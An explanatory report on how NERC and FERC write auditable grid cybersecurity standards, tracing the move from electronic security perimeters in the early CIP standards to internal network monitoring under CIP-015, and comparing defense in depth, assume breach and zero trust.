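# From electronic security perimeters to internal network monitoring in grid cybersecurity rules

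## Who writes the grid's cybersecurity rules, and what makes a rule auditable

Control-center operators on North America's high-voltage electric grid use computer networks to monitor voltages and power flows and to send commands that open or close circuit breakers many miles away. An intruder on those networks could send the same commands, so electric utilities must follow a set of security rules called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, whose first version dates from 2008.

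For most of their history, the CIP standards required utilities to control and monitor traffic crossing the boundary of a control network, but not to monitor traffic between machines inside it. In January 2023, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US agency that approves reliability rules for the grid, ordered that gap closed. Two new standards, CIP-015-1 and CIP-015-2, will require internal network security monitoring, which means collecting and analyzing traffic inside the boundary to find intruders who have already crossed it. They take effect in stages from October 2028 to October 2031.

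FERC ordered these standards, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) wrote them. NERC is a nonprofit company that drafts the grid's reliability standards, puts them to an industry vote and enforces them under FERC's oversight.

### Section 215 of the Federal Power Act

Until 2005 the grid's reliability rules were voluntary. NERC's predecessor, founded in 1968, three years after a blackout across the Northeast, relied on peer pressure to make its members comply. In August 2003 another blackout left more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada without power and cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that utilities' violations of NERC's voluntary standards had contributed directly to the outage. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) describes how Congress then enacted, almost verbatim, a text that NERC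 and a coalition of industry groups had agreed on years earlier. It became section 215 of the Federal Power Act. FERC certified NERC as the national standards body in 2006.

Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, NERC must file every proposed standard with FERC. FERC may approve a standard if it finds it "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest", and it must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. If FERC disapproves all or part of a standard, it must send the standard back to NERC and cannot rewrite the text itself. First and Faugust, both lawyers at FERC, call this a "thumbs up or thumbs down role".

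FERC may also order NERC to submit a standard on "a specific matter", and the monitoring standards came from such an order. FERC's *Internal Network Security Monitoring for High and Medium Impact Bulk Electric System* (2023), also known as Order No. 887, set a 15-month deadline and three security objectives: utilities should know what their normal internal traffic looks like, detect unauthorized activity, and keep records that an attacker cannot easily erase. FERC left NERC to turn those objectives into binding text.

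FERC can also approve a standard and order changes to it in the same document. In June 2025, FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), or Order No. 907, approved NERC's first monitoring standard and gave NERC 12 months to widen it. This option is useful because FERC cannot edit standards itself. Sending the standard back would have left utilities with no monitoring duty while NERC redrafted it.

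NERC may fine a utility for a violation after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and FERC can review the fine or impose one of its own. NERC delegates much of the day-to-day auditing to regional organizations. If NERC ignores an order, the statute lets FERC take whatever action is "necessary or appropriate" against it. The statute explicitly covers cybersecurity, but it excludes local distribution lines, does not apply in Alaska or Hawaii, and does not allow standards that require a utility to build new generation or transmission capacity.

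### How the industry votes

Anyone may propose a standard by submitting a request that describes its scope and its benefit to reliability. A committee of industry representatives decides whether to accept the request and appoints a drafting team of industry experts. NERC staff provide legal and technical writing support. The team publishes a draft for 45 days of comment, and the ballot runs during the last ten days. For approval, NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) requires at least 75 percent of the members who signed up for the ballot to respond and at least two thirds of the weighted vote to be in favor. A vote against counts only if the voter explains it in a comment.

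NERC sorts voters into ten segments, among them electricity generators and large and small end users, and calculates the share of yes votes within each. The weighted result is the average of those shares across the segments that voted. In one example from NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024), 346 votes were in favor and 116 against, so 75 percent of the votes cast were yes. The yes shares of the eight segments that voted add up to 5.491, which gives an average of 68.6 percent, just above the approval threshold. The difference comes largely from one segment in which only 7 of 17 voters were in favor, because it counts as much in the average as another segment with 240 votes.

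If the ballot succeeds, NERC's Board of Trustees decides whether to adopt the standard, and NERC then files it with FERC. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) shows how much ballot results can vary. CIP-015-2 won 84.33 percent in its first ballot. A drafting team may skip the final ballot only at 85 percent or more, so the standard went to a second vote and won 87.33 percent. CIP-014-4, a standard on the physical security of substations, got 11.67 percent in 2024. It needed three more rounds, at 47, 57 and finally 79 percent, to clear two thirds. CIP-015-2 was written in response to a direct order from FERC and CIP-014-4 was not, which may partly explain the difference, though the two standards also have very different requirements.

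Many of the voters would have to pay for and comply with the rule they are voting on. Section 215 was designed this way because the people who run the equipment know what it can do, and federal approval is meant to check their self-interest. NERC has concluded that the procedure needs to be faster. In February 2026 its board accepted a plan to concentrate on comments early and use ballots at the end to confirm consensus, and NERC expects to put the rule changes to the board in spring 2027. *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the plan also includes quicker routes for urgent regulatory projects.

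### The parts of a standard

A finished standard contains both binding text and material that helps auditors and utilities interpret it. NERC treats only the first three parts below as enforceable.

| Part | What it contains | Binding on the utility? |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Which kinds of organization and facility the standard covers | Yes |
| Requirement | Who must do what, under which conditions, to reach what result | Yes |
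| Effective date | When each requirement starts to apply | Yes |
| Measure | Examples of evidence that may show compliance | No |
| Violation risk factor | How much a breach of the requirement could matter to the grid | No |
| Violation severity level | How far a utility fell short of the requirement | No |

The size of a fine depends partly on the risk factor, which is the same for every violation of a requirement, and the severity level, which reflects how far the violator fell short. For example, CIP-014-4 would require the owner of transmission lines to identify, at least once every 36 months, the substations that need a risk assessment. An owner who did so in month 38 would violate the same requirement as one who never did, so the risk factor would be the same for both, but their severity levels would differ.

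An implementation plan accompanies the standard and gives utilities time to buy equipment and train staff. The industry votes on the plan separately. For a large package of revised CIP standards that FERC approved in March 2026, the plan allows roughly two years, and utilities that are ready sooner may switch early.

NERC's staff and the drafting team also prepare audit worksheets while they write the standard, so that auditors and drafters interpret the requirement the same way.

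### What an auditor needs

A rule is auditable when an outsider can determine from evidence whether a utility complied with it. NERC's *Reliability Standards Development* (2022), part of its rules of procedure, makes this a general aim by requiring standards to enable NERC and its regional organizations to measure performance and hold owners and operators accountable.

A rule that only required utilities to "keep the control network secure" would not be auditable. Two auditors could inspect the same network and disagree, and the utility could not know in advance which records to keep. A rule that required utilities to review every firewall setting once a year and write down the reason for each would be auditable, because an auditor could check the list of settings against the dates and reasons. But a clean audit would show only that somebody did the review, because a careless review can leave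 the same records as a good one.

Some reliability rules set a result that auditors can check using power system data, but security is harder to measure. A utility with no known break-in last year may have had good defenses, no attackers, or an intruder it failed to notice. Security rules therefore tend to require a process or a capability, and the auditor looks for proof that it exists and works. In Order No. 887, FERC asked for "objective-based" standards, which state the result and leave the method to the utility. Such a rule can work for utilities with very different equipment, but the auditor has to judge whether the chosen method achieves the result.

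FERC and NERC recently disagreed over how much outsiders should be able to see of utilities' exceptions to CIP requirements. Since 2008, a utility whose old equipment cannot meet a requirement has had to apply for an exception, justify it, and submit an alternative protection and a plan for eventually ending the exception. In the package that FERC approved in March 2026, NERC proposed replacing this procedure with the phrase "per system capability". A utility would decide for itself whether its system could meet the requirement, choose its own alternative if it could not, and keep documents to show an auditor. NERC pointed out that applications had fallen sharply and that the change would reduce paperwork.

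FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), or Order No. 919, approved the standards but objected to exceptions that utilities could grant themselves without reporting them. FERC ordered NERC to write clear criteria for these exceptions, require utilities to report when they use them, and send FERC anonymized totals every year. FERC did not require utilities to get approval in advance.

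NERC's version was auditable in a narrow sense, since an auditor could always ask for the documents. But without criteria for "incapable", the auditor would have little basis for checking the utility's judgment, and between audits nobody outside the utility would know how many exceptions there were. FERC's remedy addresses both problems but keeps some of the paperwork NERC wanted to remove.

### Which systems the rules cover

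The CIP standards apply to particular machines, and their vocabulary is easier to follow on a small example. Take a utility with the following equipment:

- an operator workstation in a control center, where staff watch the grid and issue commands
- a data server in the same room, which gathers measurements from the field and sends the commands out
- a firewall, which filters all traffic between those two machines and the outside
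- an authentication server on the outer side of the firewall, which checks the identity of anyone trying to log in from elsewhere
- a data link that runs from the control center, through the firewall, to a substation with a protected network of its own

The workstation and the data server together form a BES Cyber System, a group of computers or devices that performs a reliability task for the Bulk Electric System (BES), roughly the high-voltage grid. The devices that operate the substation's breakers form another. Each utility uses criteria in a standard called CIP-002 to rate its BES Cyber Systems as high, medium or low impact, based on the harm to the grid if someone disabled, compromised or misused them. The rating determines which controls in the other CIP standards apply. In the example, the control center's system is high impact and the substation's is medium. The requirements for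 low impact systems are lighter, but they are growing. CIP-003-11, which FERC approved in March 2026, adds controls, such as detecting malicious communications, for low impact sites that outsiders can reach over a network (Federal Register, 2026).

The logical border around the workstation and the data server is their electronic security perimeter, and the firewall interface through which traffic crosses it is an electronic access point. A BES Cyber System has external routable connectivity (ERC) if a device outside its perimeter can reach it over a two-way connection that uses a routable protocol. Messages in a routable protocol, such as the internet protocol, carry addresses that let them pass from network to network. The substation has ERC if the control center's data server reaches it this way. It would not have ERC if an old point-to-point serial line replaced the link and no routable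 connection remained. Order No. 887 covers every high impact system but only those medium impact systems that have ERC, so a utility can have different duties at two substations of equal importance to the grid, depending on how it wired them.

Two more categories cover the systems that protect the others. Electronic access control or monitoring systems (EACMS), such as firewalls and authentication servers, control or monitor electronic access to a perimeter or to the BES Cyber Systems themselves. Physical access control systems (PACS) do the same for doors and rooms. A server that controls which badges open the control center would be a PACS, but NERC's definition excludes hardware mounted at the door, such as the badge reader. FERC has approved revised definitions of all these terms to cover virtual machines, and they take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves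 Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

EACMS and PACS often sit outside the perimeter they protect, as the authentication server in the example does, and machines inside tend to trust them. FERC widened the monitoring standard in 2025 on the grounds that an attacker who takes over such a system can send traffic into the perimeter as trusted communication. Whoever controls the authentication server can approve their own login, and the firewall will let the session through.

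## The electronic security perimeter in the early standards

NERC first wrote the electronic security perimeter into a cybersecurity rule in 2003, when compliance was still voluntary. By the end of 2013, FERC had approved five versions of mandatory CIP standards, and in all of them the perimeter determined where a utility had to control and monitor network traffic.

### Urgent Action Standard 1200

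The rule responded to a known problem with outside access. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NERC Acts on Electronic Security Concerns* describes a 1997 assessment by a federal advisory committee on telecommunications security, which found paths from utilities' corporate networks to some grid controls. Anyone with the right phone number could trip certain circuit breakers, and utilities had not changed some remote-access passwords in years. The utilities did little about these flaws until FERC threatened government action after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

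A team of industry experts then drafted a standard, and NERC put it to a vote in May 2003 under an urgent procedure. In *Request to Approve Proposed Cyber Security Standard* (2003), the team's chair, Noble, warned voters that rejecting it might harm the grid's reliability. NERC's board adopted the standard on August 13, 2003 (Noble, *Standard Authorization Request Form*, 2003), the day before the great blackout began.

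Urgent Action Standard 1200 protected "critical cyber assets", meaning the computers, software and communications networks essential to reliable operation. According to a 2004 presentation by KEMA, a consulting firm, section 1203 dealt with the electronic security perimeter and section 1204 with electronic access controls, and the next two sections covered physical perimeters and physical access controls. The standard covered only control centers. It also excluded distributed control systems, which run equipment in power plants, and had no real sanctions, according to the trade magazine Control.

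NERC renewed the standard twice and replaced it in June 2006 with eight new ones, CIP-002 to CIP-009. FERC made these mandatory in the United States through Order No. 706, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008).

### What counts as inside

NERC's *Draft Version 1 Cyber Security Standard 1300* (2004), an early draft of the permanent rules, defined the perimeter as "the logical border surrounding the network or group of sub-networks" that linked the critical cyber assets, "and for which access is controlled". The border is logical because it follows network connections rather than walls, so two computers on the same desk can be on opposite sides of it. A separate standard, CIP-006, required a physical perimeter around everything inside the electronic one.

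The version 5 definition, which FERC quoted in Order No. 887, draws the perimeter around any network that BES Cyber Systems connect to through a routable protocol. A perimeter therefore exists wherever such a network exists, even if the network has no outside connection. The definition doesn't mention controlling access, which is a separate duty.

*CIP-005*, from the software company TIBCO, reproduces the early wording of the rules. Under that wording, a link between two perimeters was outside both, but its end points inside each perimeter counted as access points, as did dial-up modems. In the example network, the data link from the control center to the substation is therefore outside both perimeters, and each end needs an access point.

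The perimeter was also part of NERC's definition of an attack. *Cyber Security Standards CIP 002 009* (2005), a later NERC draft, defined a cyber security incident as a malicious or suspicious event that compromised a perimeter or disrupted a critical cyber asset, or was an attempt to do either. This definition arguably excluded an employee with valid access quietly copying data.

### From version 1 to version 5

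Under version 1, each utility used its own risk assessment to decide which of its facilities were critical, and then identified the computers essential to them. FERC approved versions 2 and 3 in 2009 and 2010, although they only partly met the requirements of Order No. 706. In April 2012 it approved version 4, which replaced the utilities' own assessments with 17 uniform criteria. In the same order, FERC gave NERC until March 31, 2013 to file standards that fully complied with Order No. 706.

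NERC filed version 5 two months before that deadline. FERC approved it in Order No. 791, *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013), and let utilities skip version 4. Version 5 introduced the BES Cyber System and the high, medium and low impact ratings. Every BES Cyber System was rated at least low impact, so none fell completely outside the rules. But low impact systems did not need a defined perimeter, and version 5 set no specific technical controls for them. FERC ordered NERC to fix the lack of controls.

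### Why a perimeter suited a first mandatory rule

A new rule has to specify which machines it covers, and a perimeter does this in a way that both utilities and auditors can check. Once a utility had drawn a perimeter around its critical machines, CIP-007, the standard on securing individual devices, also applied to the non-critical machines on the network inside it, because an attacker could use one of them to reach the others.

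An auditor can check the perimeter on a network diagram. Every connection that crosses it should pass through an access point on the utility's list, and an unlisted modem is a violation that requires little interpretation. This mattered in 2008 because much of version 1 was open to interpretation. It allowed utilities to apply "reasonable business judgment" and, in places, to accept a risk instead of meeting a requirement. FERC ordered NERC to remove both provisions.

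Firewalls also give auditors good evidence. A deny-by-default firewall blocks all traffic that its rules do not permit, so the rules are a complete list of what may cross. An auditor can read the list and ask the utility to justify each entry. Traffic inside a network has no comparable list, because machines there can usually contact each other without permission from a central device.

The perimeter also helped protect old equipment, because a utility could put a modern firewall in front of it without replacing it. Entergy, a utility, told FERC that most of the field equipment its staff reached remotely could not be upgraded to support two-factor authentication, in which a user proves their identity in two different ways. The 1997 assessment had found similar weaknesses, where outsiders could reach controls that had little protection of their own.

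A sharp border also leaves whatever falls outside it with less protection. In the early versions, a device could be a critical cyber asset only if it used a routable protocol or had a dial-up connection. A group of power producers supported this test because it was objective. The ISA99 Team, a group from a standards committee on industrial control security, objected that testing and experience had shown that other protocols were vulnerable too.

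NERC's *Consideration of Issues and Directives* (2012), a working document by the team that drafted version 5, explains why the team dropped the blanket exclusion but kept connectivity as a condition for some requirements. Without that condition, a utility might have had to add a routable connection to an isolated device just to deliver anti-malware updates or collect alerts, which would have given attackers a new way in.

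The standards also set no limit on how many machines one perimeter could contain. A utility could put its whole control center inside a single perimeter and still comply, though an intruder who got in could then reach more machines.

### What CIP-005 required at the boundary

Version 1 of CIP-005, the standard on electronic security perimeters, required utilities to place every critical cyber asset inside a perimeter, identify the access points, deny access by default, and monitor and log access around the clock. The monitoring had to raise an alert for attempted or successful unauthorized access where technically feasible; otherwise, the utility had to review the logs at least every 90 days. The utility also had to assess the access points for vulnerabilities once a year.

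Version 1 required "strong" controls to verify the identity of people logging in from outside the perimeter. FERC found the word too vague and told NERC to give examples of technologies that would satisfy the requirement, while still allowing equivalents. A later revision added two-factor authentication for remote access.

Version 5 shifted the emphasis of CIP-005 from the perimeter as a whole to the individual access points. All external routable connectivity had to pass through an identified access point, where the utility had to specify which inbound and outbound traffic it permitted, record a reason for each permission, and deny all other traffic.

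Version 5 also added Requirement R1.5, which requires a utility to have at least one method of detecting known or suspected malicious communications in both directions. A common choice is an intrusion detection system, which inspects traffic for signs of an attack and raises an alarm. It could detect malicious code in messages that a firewall allowed because the sender's address was on its approved list.

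R1.5 applies only at the access points of high and medium impact systems at control centers. A medium impact substation needs an access point that denies traffic by default, but it does not have to check permitted traffic for attacks. In its 2022 proposal to close this gap, FERC identified R1.5 as the only CIP requirement to monitor network traffic for malicious communications.

### What CIP-007 required on each device

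The CIP standards also required protections inside the perimeter. Under CIP-007, utilities had to guard against malicious code and log security events on the machines there. Version 5 requires a utility to document how it handles the risk of malicious code for each BES Cyber System, but lets it choose the method. For example, a utility could use antivirus software on an operator workstation and a different protection on a device that cannot run it.

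The logging requirement covers successful logins, failed logins and detected malicious code. It applies to high and medium impact systems and to their associated EACMS and PACS, such as the authentication server in the example. CIP-007 only requires a system to record the events it can detect, so how much a log contains depends on the device. A simple controller that accepts commands without a password, for example, has no logins to record.

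Another standard in version 5, CIP-010, requires utilities to keep a record of how each device should be configured, including its operating system and installed software. NERC calls this record a baseline configuration. For high impact systems, utilities must check for unauthorized changes at least every 35 days. A check could reveal that someone had installed a new program on the data server, but the baseline does not describe which machines normally communicate with each other.

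A utility could use internal traffic monitoring to help comply with CIP-007, but FERC pointed out that it did not have to, because a list of the events its devices were logging could be enough evidence for an auditor. The standards therefore required utilities to monitor the devices inside a perimeter but not the traffic between them.

### Which traffic a utility had to watch

Under version 5, the example network's control center is high impact, and its substation is medium impact with external routable connectivity.

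| Traffic | Crosses an access point? | Required controls on the traffic |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer elsewhere logs in to the operator workstation | Yes, at the control center | Access permissions and detection of malicious communications |
| The data server sends a command to the substation | Yes, at both ends | Access permissions at both ends, but detection only at the control center |
| The workstation contacts the data server | No | None |
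| One breaker controller contacts another in the substation | No | None |

Suppose an attacker hides malicious code in a software update from a trusted supplier, and the utility installs it on the operator workstation. The attacker can then use the workstation to look for other machines, find the data server and log in to it with an operator's stolen password. None of this traffic passes through the firewall. The data server's log would contain a successful login by a real operator from the usual workstation, which might not look suspicious.

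If the attacker then used the data server to send a command to open a breaker, the command would cross the access point on its way to the substation. A detection system at the access point could inspect the command, but it would be correctly formed and come from the machine that normally sends such commands. Records of the earlier traffic could have shown the workstation contacting one machine after another, which operators' computers rarely do.

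The boundary controls could still catch this attacker if the malicious code has to contact its operator for instructions, as it often does. R1.5 covers outbound traffic too at a control center, and the firewall should block connections to unapproved destinations. An attacker who used an approved connection, or whose code needed no further instructions, would be more likely to avoid both controls.

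### The order for a second defensive measure

In July 2007, before it approved version 1 of the standards, FERC proposed that utilities use at least two defensive measures "in a defense in depth posture when constructing an electronic security perimeter". Defense in depth means layering protections so that one failure does not leave a system exposed. FERC reasoned that any one measure depends on how well people maintain it.

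NERC and most utilities that commented on the proposal opposed it. NERC accepted that extra layers made sense at control centers but questioned their value at substations and power plants. It assumed that the second layer would often be another firewall from a different manufacturer. Each additional device would delay the data, take up space and power, and add another point where the connection could fail. Two utilities, Arkansas Electric and Duke, argued that the CIP standards already provided depth by combining physical security, access controls and protections on devices.

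The ISA99 Team and Juniper, a maker of network equipment, supported FERC. The ISA99 Team considered a single layer of protection at the edge inadequate for control networks. It opposed exempting old equipment because a utility could divide its network into segments and isolate the vulnerable controllers. Segmentation would have put some of the added protection inside the perimeter.

FERC adopted its proposal in Order No. 706 and answered the objections. It said that new equipment was fast enough that an extra device would not slow the data, and that a utility with older equipment could apply for an exception. It also said that security devices could often be set to let operations continue if the devices failed. FERC rejected physical security as the other layer because it cannot stop an electronic attack, and called a single electronic device "too easy to bypass".

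Two utilities, San Diego Gas & Electric and Entergy, worried that FERC preferred protections "in front of" systems to protections "inside" them. FERC replied that it had no such preference and was not prescribing a mechanism, and it left the details to NERC. Order No. 706 therefore allowed NERC to choose internal monitoring as the second measure but did not require it.

In its 2012 working document, NERC explained that machines should not "lose all perimeter protection if one measure fails" or is misconfigured. The drafting team read FERC's order as requiring more than a duplicate firewall, so it chose to add inspection for malicious traffic at the boundary, which became Requirement R1.5.

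The choice of an intrusion detection system fits the wording of the directive, which was about how to construct a perimeter. It was also better than a second firewall, because it can find attacks in traffic that a firewall permits. But both measures work at the access point, so neither inspects messages that stay inside the perimeter.

R1.5 was also narrower than FERC's Order No. 706 of 2008, which called for two measures at every perimeter unless a utility could justify an exception on technical grounds. Version 5 required the second measure only at control centers, a limit much like the one NERC had argued for in 2007. When FERC approved version 5, it ordered changes on four subjects, including low impact systems and portable devices such as thumb drives, but defense in depth was not among them. The second measure became binding in July 2016, more than eight years after Order No. 706.

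NERC's drafting team claimed to have also provided depth inside the perimeter. Order No. 706 had asked for guidance on "mutual distrust", a posture for protecting control systems from the outside world. In response, the team cited the full set of CIP standards, which it described as covering both internal and external threats through staff vetting, secure system design, and monitoring and alerts. This is a reasonable defense of version 5 as a whole, since an infected workstation, for example, might well trigger an antivirus alert. But the controls applied to people, devices and access, and none required a utility to monitor the traffic between two machines inside the perimeter.

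In Order No. 706, FERC had already called the 90-day interval for reviewing access logs unacceptable, because in that time an attacker could get into one critical system and spread through the enterprise without the utility knowing. Its remedy was to have people review the logs more often, generally at least weekly. It wanted some manual review even where automatic alerts existed, since a person might notice a form of attack that the software did not recognize.

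ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that audit utilities for NERC, and the grid operator SPP objected that there was too much to read, because the firewalls at a control center could log several million events a day. FERC agreed that reviewers could look at samples or filtered logs. NERC's drafting team settled on a review every two weeks and moved the requirement from CIP-005 to CIP-007, where it covered logs from devices throughout the system.

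## Assume breach, defense in depth and zero trust

When NERC added traffic inspection at control centers in version 5, it gave utilities a second layer of defense at a perimeter they already protected. Adding layers is called defense in depth, which people often confuse with assume breach and zero trust. Assume breach is the premise that an attacker is already inside the network. Zero trust is a way of building networks so that no person or machine gets access just by being inside. Internal monitoring follows from assume breach, but a utility can monitor its network thoroughly without adopting zero trust.

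### What each idea means

Defense in depth means using several different kinds of protection, wherever they are placed and whomever they are meant to stop. A utility with two firewalls, a locked door and a guard has defense in depth, even if it fully trusts every employee and machine behind them.

Assume breach is a premise for planning and does not prescribe a particular control. Microsoft's *Assurance monitoring and testing* calls it a mindset that guides investment, design and daily operations, in which staff treat even internal networks and accounts as already compromised. Planners who accept this premise have to ask how quickly they would notice an intruder, how far the intruder could get and how they would recover. This tends to shift spending toward detection and response. Microsoft (2016), for example, advised customers to consider spending more, relative to prevention, on detecting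 and responding to breaches of their most valuable systems.

Zero trust is an architecture whose standard definition comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that publishes technical guidance. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) describes a network whose owner assumes it is compromised and therefore evaluates each access request separately. When someone asks to use a database, for example, software called a policy engine checks who is asking, from which device, and whether that device is in good condition. If it approves the request, a gateway opens a connection to that database for that session. The approval does not extend to any other system, and requests from the organization's own network must meet the same requirements as those from outside.

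Rose and colleagues want to shrink what they call the "implicit trust zone", which they compare to an airport boarding area where everyone is trusted because they passed the same security checkpoint. The inside of an electronic security perimeter is largely such a zone. In the airport, a second scanner at the checkpoint would add depth, cameras in the boarding area would be internal monitoring, and zero trust would put a separate check at every door beyond the checkpoint.

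NERC's *Internal Network Security Monitoring Feasibility Study Report* (2024) compares internal monitoring to guards watching cameras in the hallways of a secure building. NERC writes that such monitoring is based on the assumption that "attackers have already compromised the network perimeter" or that someone inside is misusing legitimate access. This applies the assume-breach principle to one control, but monitoring only detects suspicious activity and doesn't block it. FERC defined internal monitoring as something a utility applies within a trust zone, so the zone remains, and the machines inside can go on accepting each other's messages.

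Zero trust builds on the premise of assume breach, and Microsoft's description of assume breach could almost describe zero trust. The difference matters for a regulator because a utility could meet a monitoring rule by adding sensors to its existing network, whereas zero trust would require it to change how its machines grant access.

### From the Jericho Forum to federal policy

The public campaign against relying on perimeters began with the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs who called their idea "de-perimeterisation". Howells's *World without frontiers* dates the group's official founding to January 2004, after some months of informal discussion.

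The group's original motive was to make business easier, and had little to do with intruders. *Visioning White Paper* (Bleech, 2005), which had contributors from companies such as Airbus, BP and Rolls-Royce, argued that security built as concentric walls around a private network got in the way of business. Companies wanted to outsource work, cut network costs and collaborate with suppliers over the internet, but the walls only made sense if each company owned and controlled all its own infrastructure. The argument was weaker for grid control centers, which had much less reason to open their networks to outsiders.

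In May 2007 the Jericho Forum issued a version of its principles, which it called commandments. Under these principles, boundary firewalls could remain as basic protection, but individual systems and data had to protect themselves, and every device had to stay secure on an untrusted network. Two months later, FERC proposed its second defensive measure for the grid's perimeters.

The term "zero trust" came from Forrester, a research and advisory firm. In *No More Chewy Centers*, Kindervag (2010) compared the usual corporate network to an M&M, with a hard shell and a soft center. His main example was Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker at a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. Cummings had access to the clients' passwords and agreed to sell credit reports to a crime ring for $60 each. He left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had programmed let his partners keep downloading reports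 until 2002. They stole about 30,000 identities. The credit bureaus never noticed, and the scheme was discovered only because one of their customers, Ford's credit company, questioned its bills.

Kindervag proposed three changes:

- secure every connection, wherever it comes from
- give each user only the access the job requires, and enforce this strictly
- inspect and log all traffic, internal as well as external

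The last of these corresponds to internal monitoring. Kindervag credited part of it to network security monitoring, a practice Richard Bejtlich had described in a book. FERC later defined internal monitoring as a subset of the same practice. The grid rule and zero trust therefore both draw on network security monitoring, but the grid rule adopts only the monitoring.

Three months after Kindervag's report, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, publicly endorsed the premise. Fox News' *NSA Speaks Out on WikiLeaks Cybersecurity* quotes Debora Plunkett, head of the agency's defensive branch, as saying that it had to build systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in". She said it could not trust components that an attacker might already have compromised. She also described work on sensors that the agency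 would eventually place inside its own infrastructure to detect threats, connecting assume breach with internal monitoring more than a decade before FERC's order.

Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (November 2014) explained how a team of Microsoft employees simulated real break-ins to test the company's cloud services, under a strategy it called Assume Breach. Microsoft said it had worked this way for many years, though most customers did not know.

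NIST's definition followed in 2020, and in January 2022 the White House budget office made zero trust a policy for federal agencies. *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (Young, 2022) required agencies to meet specific goals by the end of the 2024 fiscal year, including encrypting web traffic even inside their own networks and starting to divide their perimeters into isolated environments. FERC's proposal for internal monitoring, published in the Federal Register a day after the policy, was much more modest because it would have left the perimeters as they were.

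Young's memorandum also shows how zero trust and internal monitoring can conflict. Encrypting internal traffic hides it from intruders but also from the defenders' sensors. A device that can decrypt everything is an attractive target, and under zero trust an agency has to assume that someone could compromise its monitoring tools too. Young suggested that close inspection fits best where a network guards sensitive data and has few users and predictable destinations. Elsewhere, agencies could still look for anomalies in the details that encryption leaves visible. Traffic on a control network is usually more predictable than on an office network, so monitoring suits the grid better than it suits most federal agencies.

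### When the idea was mainstream

The length of the grid's delay depends on the starting date, and the idea was familiar long before most organizations acted on it.

Some evidence supports a date as early as 2007. Security Today's *Survey Reveals Growing Awareness of Need for De-Perimeterization Solutions* (2007) reported on a poll of security chiefs at mostly large, global companies. But the Jericho Forum, a group that existed to promote de-perimeterization, had polled its own members, so the survey is weak evidence of what anyone else thought.

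The evidence is much better by the end of 2010. Kindervag's argument had spread beyond security specialists within weeks, when CU Times' *Trust No One* (2010) presented it to people who run credit unions. Plunkett made her remarks in December. Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, commented that her point "wasn't exactly a revelation", as he thought good security had always allowed for breaches. An analyst at the research firm Securosis found it "mind-boggling" to work out how an organization would act on the premise. The two reactions are compatible, because Rash was judging the idea and the analyst was considering how to carry it out.

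The Jericho Forum shut down in the autumn of 2013 on the grounds that it had succeeded. Dobson and Hietala (2013), who helped run it, wrote that the whole industry now understood de-perimeterisation, though they may have exaggerated their own success. In April of that year, Forrester had told NIST in *Developing a Framework to Improve Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013) that the hard-shell philosophy was still "widespread". Forrester had an interest in saying so because it sold advice on replacing that philosophy, but Young wrote as late as 2022 that moving away from trusted networks would be new to most organizations, even though the concepts were not.

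The end of 2010 is therefore a reasonable date for when assume breach became a mainstream idea, though not a mainstream practice. FERC ordered internal monitoring 12 years after that date, and the first utilities have to comply nearly 18 years after it, in October 2028.

Most of this evidence concerns office networks, and control systems have older equipment and different priorities. That would justify a somewhat later date for the grid, but probably not later than 2013. Forrester's submission to NIST that year covered critical infrastructure and listed utilities among the industries that needed to change. FERC approved version 5 the same year, without a requirement to monitor internal traffic. Counting from the end of 2013 would shorten the delay by three years, to about nine years until FERC's order and 15 until the first compliance date.

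### Three tests of the definitions

An operator at the example control center might misuse a valid login. Defense in depth adds safeguards such as background checks, a badge reader and a second proof of identity, but the operator may well pass all of them because they are meant to admit authorized people.

A utility that assumed breach would record what each account does, limit the damage any one account could cause, and practice shutting an account down. Zero trust would restrict the operator to the systems the job requires and check each new session. Rose and colleagues concede that a malicious employee in human resources could still open the employee database, because their account has permission. They expect software that compares requests with past behavior to catch some of this misuse.

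Internal monitoring has a similar limit, since an order to open a breaker would look normal if it were sent in the usual way from the usual workstation. The Jericho Forum's principle of separating duties and privileges for high-value assets fits this case better. A utility could apply it by requiring a second person to approve the most dangerous commands.

If a trusted vendor's update is malicious, the utility's own staff install the attacker's code on the operator workstation. Under defense in depth, they would first test the update on a separate machine, run antivirus software and restrict the workstation's outbound connections. These layers can work if at least one of them does not depend on trusting the vendor.

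Under assume breach, the staff would also prepare for all of those checks to fail. They would watch how the workstation behaved after the update, keep a clean copy of the old software and know how to disconnect the workstation without losing control of the grid. Similarly, NERC expects internal monitoring to make a widespread attack through vendors with access to utility networks less likely, because utilities would detect the intrusion and respond sooner.

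Under zero trust, the utility would check the workstation's condition each time the workstation requested access. These checks might not help at first, because an update from an approved vendor could look like approved software. The main benefit would be containment, because the workstation could no longer connect freely to other machines. It would still have access to the data server, which operators need for their work.

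Suppose the utility puts the workstation and the data server behind separate firewalls, each with its own electronic security perimeter. Messages between them would then cross access points, so even without a new rule, the utility would have to apply the same version 5 controls to this internal traffic as to traffic crossing the control center's outer boundary.

This adds depth, but it may not be zero trust. If a firewall accepts anything sent from the workstation's address, it still grants access by location, and an attacker who controls the workstation gets through. Rose and colleagues accept small segments as one route to zero trust if the gateways evaluate individual requests and can adapt to new threats. They call simpler firewalls a very poor choice because these are costly to administer and slow to change. Where old equipment cannot work with a gateway of its own, they allow one gateway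 for a group of machines, but warn that it may not be able to protect each machine individually.

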